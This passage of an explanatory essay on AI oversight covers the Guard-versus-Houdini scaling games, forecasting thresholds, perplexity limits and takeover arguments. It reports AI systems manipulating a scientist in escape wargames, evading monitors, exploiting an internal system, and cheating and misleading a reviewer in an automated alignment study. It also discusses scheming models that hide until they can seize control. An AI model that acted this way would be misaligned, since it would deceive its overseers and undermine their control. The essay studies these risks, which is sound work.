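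Long encryption keys meet all three conditions as long as nobody finds a better attack than trying every key. Most of the filters and reviewers in earlier sections fail the second or third condition, and a larger budget for the same kind of filter or reviewer does not fix that.

### Could AI safety rest on guarantees?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI safety on this kind of protection, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification. People would not have to trust the AI or understand its reasoning. More capable AI could help by writing proofs that would take humans too long. The Lean proofs of 2026 make that part of the plan look much more realistic than it did in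 2024.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to specify most of the harms people worry about. There is no formula for a misleading answer, manipulation, or research advice that brings someone closer to a weapon. Even in mathematics, where every term has an exact definition, specialists often write formal statements that are wrong. A specification of harm would have to cover people and institutions, and it would rely on a model of the world that could also be wrong.

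Supporters can reply that a rule can define a limited set of clearly safe actions and block everything else, as the truck's rule does, so it doesn't need to describe every harm. This works for an AI that keeps a power grid within voltage limits or moves money between approved accounts, but it works badly for a general assistant because the safe set would exclude most of what people want from it. For now, guarantees look most useful for limiting an AI system's access to things like files, accounts and machines. They offer much less protection against harm from what the system tells people.

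## How far breakdowns can be predicted

Most oversight of AI has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so it will probably stop being enough at some level of capability. Developers would like to know that level before a model reaches it. People in other fields have located such thresholds in four ways.

| How people find the threshold | Example | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Derive it from theory | The stability condition for steam governors | Equations that cover the system and its safety layer together |
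| Extrapolate a trend | The falling cost of trying every DES key | A steady trend and a known level at which the layer fails |
| Measure it by experiment | The point where more searching against a reward model makes answers worse | A safe way to push past the threshold, in conditions close to real use |
| Discover it through failure | The attack that cost HAWK-256 26 bits of security | Nothing, but they must be able to survive the failure |

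With a suitable theory, AI developers could predict a breakdown before anyone had built the dangerous system, but they are a long way from having one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them.

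Trends are easier to find, because developers measure their models constantly. DES suited extrapolation because brute force depended mainly on the price of computing, and the number of keys was known. Trends in AI are harder to extrapolate because they change speed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index of overall capability roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did in late 2025. A straight line drawn just before either change would have predicted about half the growth that followed. The forecast for unwritten reasoning missed by more, since Astra probably reached within months a level that the forecasters had expected around the end of the decade.

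Experiments are more promising. A developer can tell a model to evade a monitor and count how often it succeeds. But the model has to exist first, so the developer may get the result only shortly before release. To get an earlier warning, researchers have to test weaker models and extrapolate.

Developers still discover some thresholds only through failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Learning from failures in this way is acceptable only while people can recover from them.

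### Oversight as a game

The most direct attempt to predict how oversight weakens comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it and is usually more capable. Each model gets one rating for playing the Guard and another for playing the Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

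chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. If the Guard is 200 points behind, the power of ten in the formula is about 3.16, and the Guard wins 1 game in 4.16, or 24%. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins 1 in 11, or 9%. To win 99% of games, it has to be about 800 points ahead. The Guard's chance of winning changes smoothly with the rating gap, so the threshold for a breakdown depends on how much failure people are willing to accept.

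A rating in one game is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues propose that the two are related by a curve with three phases:

- **Incompetence:** below a minimum level of general ability, g₁, a model's rating in the game stays flat. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- **Payoff:** between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Its slope, α, is the number of game points that each extra point of general ability brings.
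- **Saturation:** above g₂ the rating is flat again. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

The researchers checked this curve with a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can always land on 6, 11 and 16 will win, so more intelligence stops helping once a model discovers this. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game and compared the results with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The results showed the three phases, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

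### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hidden killer through discussion | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
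| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. This high baseline makes Debate look much safer than the other games, in which a random player almost never wins.

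In Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, yet the estimated oversight success rate was the lowest of the four games, presumably because Houdinis started with a large advantage. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should both favour the overseer at the start and reward the overseer's intelligence more than the other side's.

The estimate of 10% success for the Guard in Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because it seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the models in the experiment. Among the models tested, more capable Houdinis were better at writing backdoors that worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to spot. Even the strongest Houdinis succeeded little more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% estimate.

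### Oversight in several steps

Developers hope to oversee very capable systems through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees the next. The capability gap at each step is smaller than if the first model oversaw the strongest system directly, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to each side's rating in the game. In the first case below, the game favours overseers enough that the two start with equal game ratings. In the second, the Guard starts 400 points behind in the game too.

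| Steps | Even start: each step | Even start: all steps | 400 behind: each step | 400 behind: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

If the Guard and its opponent start even, splitting the task in two puts the Guard 200 points ahead at each step. It has a 76% chance of winning each step, and so about a 58% chance of winning both (0.76 × 0.76). Adding more steps lowers the overall chance, because each is another opportunity to fail. If the Guard starts 400 points behind, it is 200 points behind at each of the two steps, and its chance of winning both is about 6% (0.24 × 0.24).

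In the second case, working upwards fails even though an overseer and a system of equal general ability would be evenly matched in that game, because the overseer is always less capable than the system it oversees. The method helps only if the task gives overseers a real advantage at equal ability, as checking a proof does.

Engels and colleagues also consider a case where oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure means permanent loss of control. With a 1% chance of failure each round, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% after about 69 rounds. With a 10% chance of failure, this takes about seven rounds.

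These figures are not forecasts for current systems. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than today's best, and the Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human. In Wargames, another model decided what happened, and it tended to repeat details. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tried to manipulate a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which answers users like. The method is more useful than the numbers, because a developer could measure both slopes for a real monitor across several generations of models and see which side gains more from each improvement.

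### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Extending a trend line assumes that abilities grow gradually. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) challenged that assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, even a long run of reassuring tests is weak evidence about the next model.

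Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. For example, a metric might count a ten-step task as failed if the model gets any step wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A record of only completed tasks shows almost no progress and then a rapid rise, even though performance on the individual steps improves steadily throughout.

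Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and changing the metric does not remove that requirement. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. One sign of the remaining jumps is that training the same model from different random starting points can produce results that fall into two separate groups. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though individual runs jump.

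For safety, the all-or-nothing metric is often the relevant one. A break-in that needs ten steps does its full damage only when all ten succeed, so the harm can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Schaeffer's argument still helps forecasters, because it implies that a finer measure could provide a warning. They would have to know which steps to measure, which is easier for a known kind of attack than for a new one. The retrieval problem allows a different kind of warning, because anyone who knows how many layers it requires can work out the threshold from a model's design, much as Vyshnegradskii could from an engine's. Nobody has a similar calculation for abilities such as deceiving a monitor.

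### Forecasting rare behaviour

A safety layer can also become inadequate when the model stays the same but more people use it. If testers try 3,000 prompts and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 1,000 prompts. That still allows up to 10,000 cases in ten million requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this problem using each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour in question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular reply even if they never see it. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the sample.

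Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million prompts will produce it one time in ten. The developer can predict this without ever having seen the behaviour. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that the share of test examples that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts.

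This is probably the closest AI testing has come to the DES forecast, but it extrapolates only to more use of the same model. A more capable successor would need new measurements. The test prompts also have to resemble those people will send, and attackers look for prompts nobody has tested.

### Thresholds in company policy

Developers have to choose thresholds even though they cannot predict them well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help novices make weapons of mass destruction, the concern behind Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success.

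A threshold of this kind marks the point at which a developer has to add safeguards. Finding the point at which those safeguards stop being enough would require a separate measurement of how much capability they can withstand.

Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted that commitments to act once a model reaches some capability depend on accurate evaluations, and warned that evaluations were not on track to meet that need. If a test misses an ability, the model can cross the threshold without the company taking the action it promised.

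Regulators could instead use a measure such as training compute, which is easier to determine, but its link to capability changes as developers become more efficient. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

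### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

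Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their plan as two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

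Perplexity has a clear advantage for this purpose because it is linked to unwritten reasoning, which is one of the things that erode monitoring. OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity falls, so preventing it from falling too far would limit some of the strain on monitoring.

It is difficult to decide how far ahead to set the limit. OpenAI published the pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the latest model's loss would leave more than two years to prepare at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

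Some of the acceleration may be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it a bigger problem that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit on loss therefore gives only a vague indication of how dangerous a model is.

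### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

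Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise its loss figure without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so blatant, but subtler changes might be hard to classify as cheating.

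The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over its reasoning text, so a limit meant to protect monitoring might weaken it.

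How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because companies that could not improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

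*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capability could jump, and the safety layers would have to handle several years of growth at once. Larsen and colleagues share this concern and would also restrict research on more efficient pretraining. They still think the original proposal would do more good than harm if a competent third party administered it, partly because developers could amend a shared standard once it existed.

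Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring comes closest to measuring a margin, because it depends on the monitor as well as the model.

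## Whether the record supports a forecast about stronger AI

Nobody can yet calculate when the safety layers around AI will stop being enough. Some researchers nevertheless forecast that the oversight of AI will fail disastrously once AI is strong enough. Their case has four premises:

1. Present oversight depends on things that present models cannot do.
2. As models become more capable, they will become able to do those things.
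3. The resulting failure will come with too little warning, or do too much damage, for people to learn from it.
4. Nothing better will be ready to replace the old methods.

The forecast depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance. At 95% each, the result is 81%, and at 50% each, it is 6%. People who disagree only moderately about the premises can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

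### Three expectations

The most pessimistic view comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers want. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking because the same logic underlies them all, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers. He compared this with evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them a taste for food and sex. Once people were clever enough to invent condoms, they could have sex without passing on their genes.

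Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in simulated games to follow instructions, limit damage and let operators shut it down. The AI passes every test, then starts to work well in areas far outside its training, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". Its skills carry over to these areas without its good behaviour. The safety methods fail together because they taught only shallow habits, and because avoiding shutdown helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Soares acknowledges that he asserts much of this position without arguing for it.

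Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. He and Nate Soares developed this point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Adler summarises it in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work afterwards, on the first attempt. The book's online supplement, which readers quote in their discussion of the computer scientist Boaz Barak's critical essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares safety testing to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town before handing him a country. His good conduct in the town is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople can still throw him out.

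In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plan on the assumption that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though they do not assume that it rises smoothly over time, because AI could speed up research. If this assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods as models improve, notice when an assumption fails and prepare for the abilities they expect next. As models' work becomes too difficult for people to review, AI would do more of the oversight and eventually most of the safety research.

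Shah and colleagues accept sudden gains in ability that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They worry less about a narrow gain because a model's other weaknesses would probably still stop it from carrying out a complex plan. The less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margin has to be.

These two views partly concern different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's plan covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. Soares and Yudkowsky worry most about systems that could overpower humanity, which may well be more capable than the AI in DeepMind's plan.

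A third group puts less weight on the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced.

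On this view, the threshold for a breakdown depends partly on what organisations let a model do. A model that can move a company's money tests the company's safeguards more severely than the same model without access to its accounts. But slow adoption is not a dependable safety layer. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can guard against the risks. Their warning supports the call for resilience but also suggests that caution about adoption will not leave enough time to build it.

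### Limits that models outgrow

Present oversight depends heavily on the limits of present models. Inability arguments, behavioural tests and the monitoring of written reasoning all rely on those limits. Lean's kernel and well-designed access controls are exceptions, but they cover little of what people want from AI. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists the growing difficulty of pre-release testing among the main developments since the previous edition.

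There is also good evidence that growth in capability removes such limits. The clearest recent case is the loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Shah and colleagues see no principled reason for AI to stop at human level. One of their examples is chess, where the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 and the best human rating ever was 2882. At those ratings, the program's expected score against the human is 98.8%. Chess is a narrow task, but a human reviewer with fixed abilities will presumably be outmatched on broader tasks too if AI keeps improving at them.

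However, a system that escapes a limit does not necessarily cause harm. Astra evaded monitoring when researchers told it to, and nobody knows how often it would do so unprompted. Overseers also improve, and the oversight scaling laws suggest that whether the overseer or the system being overseen gains more from general ability depends on the task. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes sets out the opposite case to Soares's, which is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

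The first two premises therefore support a forecast that developers will have to replace many of today's methods, but they do not establish that the change will end in disaster.

### Warning signs and second chances

Barak expects many visible failures before any fatal one. He points out that AI has improved continuously so far, and that people will have better AI to help them as the dangers grow. He also thinks models are unlikely to hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He writes that if people ignored a series of growing failures, they would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than having had only one.

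Recent incidents partly support him. The attack on Hugging Face came well before any AI could threaten humanity, and OpenAI had a chance to respond. But OpenAI took more than two months to notice that its models were exploiting an internal system, so failures may take time to become visible.

A commenter on Barak's essay describes how gradual progress could still give no useful warning. In the commenter's example, scheming models become able to hide reliably in the fifth generation, but able to seize control only in the ninth. Researchers can study schemers from the first four generations, which are bad at hiding. Generations five to eight look well behaved, and developers credit their safety methods. This silent failure would require models to wait for an opportunity that only their successors will have. Barak doubts that a model would identify with future models closely enough to do that.

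Progress could also be less gradual than Barak and DeepMind expect. Byrnes argues that current models can accumulate new knowledge only in limited ways, and that AI without this limitation might arrive through a single training run with a better algorithm. Shah and colleagues cite a search for past jumps in technology, which found that jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress have happened several times but are rare. They add that performance on even a narrow task almost never jumps from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling.

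That evidence is mostly about a model's overall ability, while a safety layer may depend on one narrow ability. Astra's jump in unwritten reasoning weakened monitoring, whether or not it made the model much more dangerous by itself. DeepMind tolerates narrow jumps because it expects other weaknesses to hold the model back, but the safety layer may already have stopped working by the time the model overcomes them. A safety margin may therefore shrink suddenly even if general ability grows smoothly.

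EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of the race between AI and its overseers. The model divides the AI labour used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, each of which tends to produce more of itself. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI find and fix part of the problem. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, compared with the somewhat arbitrary 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Halving the leakage would bring the share to just under 10%.

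Failure in this model is usually smooth but can still be fast. In the median failure, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour doubles the speed of AI development. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months.

Observed misbehaviour generally rises with actual misbehaviour, so it provides some warning. In this model, many unsafe paths resemble no safe one, so a bad reading can be strong evidence of danger. A good reading is much weaker evidence of safety, because every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. The percentages are rough. EleutherAI treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which it acknowledges is not true today. If only a fraction of it ever became self-propagating, the uncooperative share would stay small. But the model may understate the risk if some uncooperative systems are unusually good at spreading their traits.

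Even a long warning would not make the final failure survivable. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, compares strong AI to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may have plenty of relevant spacecraft experience and still get only one chance to deflect it. Clara Collier, the reviewer the piece criticises, replied in the discussion that she does not think gradual progress guarantees safety. But she thinks there is a strong argument that it might be enough, and that the book does not answer that argument adequately.

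Both sides can agree that people will get many attempts with AI that cannot destroy them and perhaps only one with AI that can. They disagree about how well what people learn from the weaker AI will apply to the stronger AI. One commenter notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting does not always matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the change matters a great deal here, because only the stronger AI would have a realistic chance of succeeding if it turned against people.

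### Can replacements be ready in time?

Some of the best evidence that stronger AI can also help overseers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, receive a score and try again.

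On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − starting result) / (perfect result − starting result)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, so exploiting the errors of a single test was not enough. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and did nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 33%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

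The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

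A smaller trial came closer to the real problem of having a weaker system align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had close scores on Epoch AI's capability index, at 156 and 158, so the trial provides little evidence about large capability gaps.

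The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, although they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The method needs a benchmark, so it cannot reduce a failure that nobody has noticed. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues expect alignment work to become slower than work on capabilities. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many runs of that length to test a remedy.

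Research that no benchmark can score is harder to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how handing it over could fail even if the AI systems doing the research are not sabotaging it. They could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had a replacement for their old methods. The models' weak results on TASTE make this concern more plausible, since a model that judges proposals poorly may also miss such errors.

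Nobody has a reliable measure of how much alignment work remains. *How hard a problem is alignment?* uses person-years of effort to rate AI safety as harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It gives one person's rough guess that the work is 10 to 20% done and not on track to finish in time. The premise that replacements will come too late is fairly weak for failures people can measure, because AI already speeds up the search for remedies, but stronger for failures they cannot measure, where AI might mainly make them more confident.

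### How far the engineering record carries over

The stability condition of a steam engine with a governor stays the same however engineers test it, so they can rely on a properly made measurement. Human attackers, unlike engines, adapt to what a defence misses, so the history of ciphers and filters is a better guide to the misuse of AI. Much of today's reward hacking falls in between, because training can reinforce behaviour that exploits a scorer's errors without the model planning it. If models start to plan against their overseers, the history of engines and valves will become less relevant.

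Developers have advantages that defenders against human attackers lack. They can copy a model, test it in the same situation thousands of times, edit its reasoning and measure its internal activity. Barak argues that developers have much more control over their models than parents have over their children.

Another difference is that engineers could usually learn from a failure and fix the system. AECL added the missing hardware to the Therac-25, and exchanges rewrote their circuit breakers after the Flash Crash. These accidents were terrible for some of the people involved, but none prevented a repair, so they are little help in judging how likely an irreversible failure is.

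People have sometimes found a threshold before an accident revealed it, as the American reactor advisers did with containment. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book accepts that engineers occasionally get something right on the first try, such as space probes. It argues that this takes solid understanding and strong predictive theories, and that AI research lacks both. OpenAI's Pachocki, who is far more optimistic about building stronger AI, agrees that a satisfactory theory is missing.

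Barak objects that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Any collection of failed safety layers also leaves out the successes, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely oversight of AI is to fail.

### Observations that would change minds

| Question in dispute | Observation | Who should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
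| Do safety methods fail together when a model's abilities spread far beyond its training? | Several generations of models gain broad new abilities, and the same methods keep working | Soares |
| Do dangerous tendencies become visible before models can hide them? | New tests reveal that an old model had been scheming throughout its use, although it passed every test of its time | Barak |
| Does general ability rise smoothly with computing, data and research effort? | One training run with ordinary resources takes a model from failure to reliable success on many unrelated tasks | Shah and colleagues |
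| Do organisations set the pace of AI's effects? | AI transforms several industries within months, before their institutions have adapted | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Can AI help to replace failing safety methods? | Automated researchers find and fix hidden failures that experimenters planted and no benchmark measured | People who expect replacements to come too late |

Soares has named evidence that could change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model, or AI passing some threshold of capability without a sharp left turn. Better answers to moral questions would not count, because he expects those anyway. He concedes that, inconveniently, most of the evidence he expected to provide advance warning is already available. Barak calls this kind of position "anti empirical".

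A commenter who shares some of the book's concerns suggested a more immediate test, in which developers would try to get failure rates close to zero on safety tasks that current models can already do, such as never deleting a user's whole codebase. Another commenter warned that researchers with this goal might mistake falling rates for real progress.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Some of the observations in the table would come too late to help governments with this choice.

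EleutherAI proposes a measurement that could come earlier, in which developers keep old models and audit them again with new methods. Anthropic's published model reports fit EleutherAI's prediction that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same model, which means the earlier audits missed some. If audits keep improving but stop finding much more in old models, the earlier audits probably caught most of what was there. A deceptive AI might be able to fake this pattern, but EleutherAI thinks that could require a significant advantage over its overseers.
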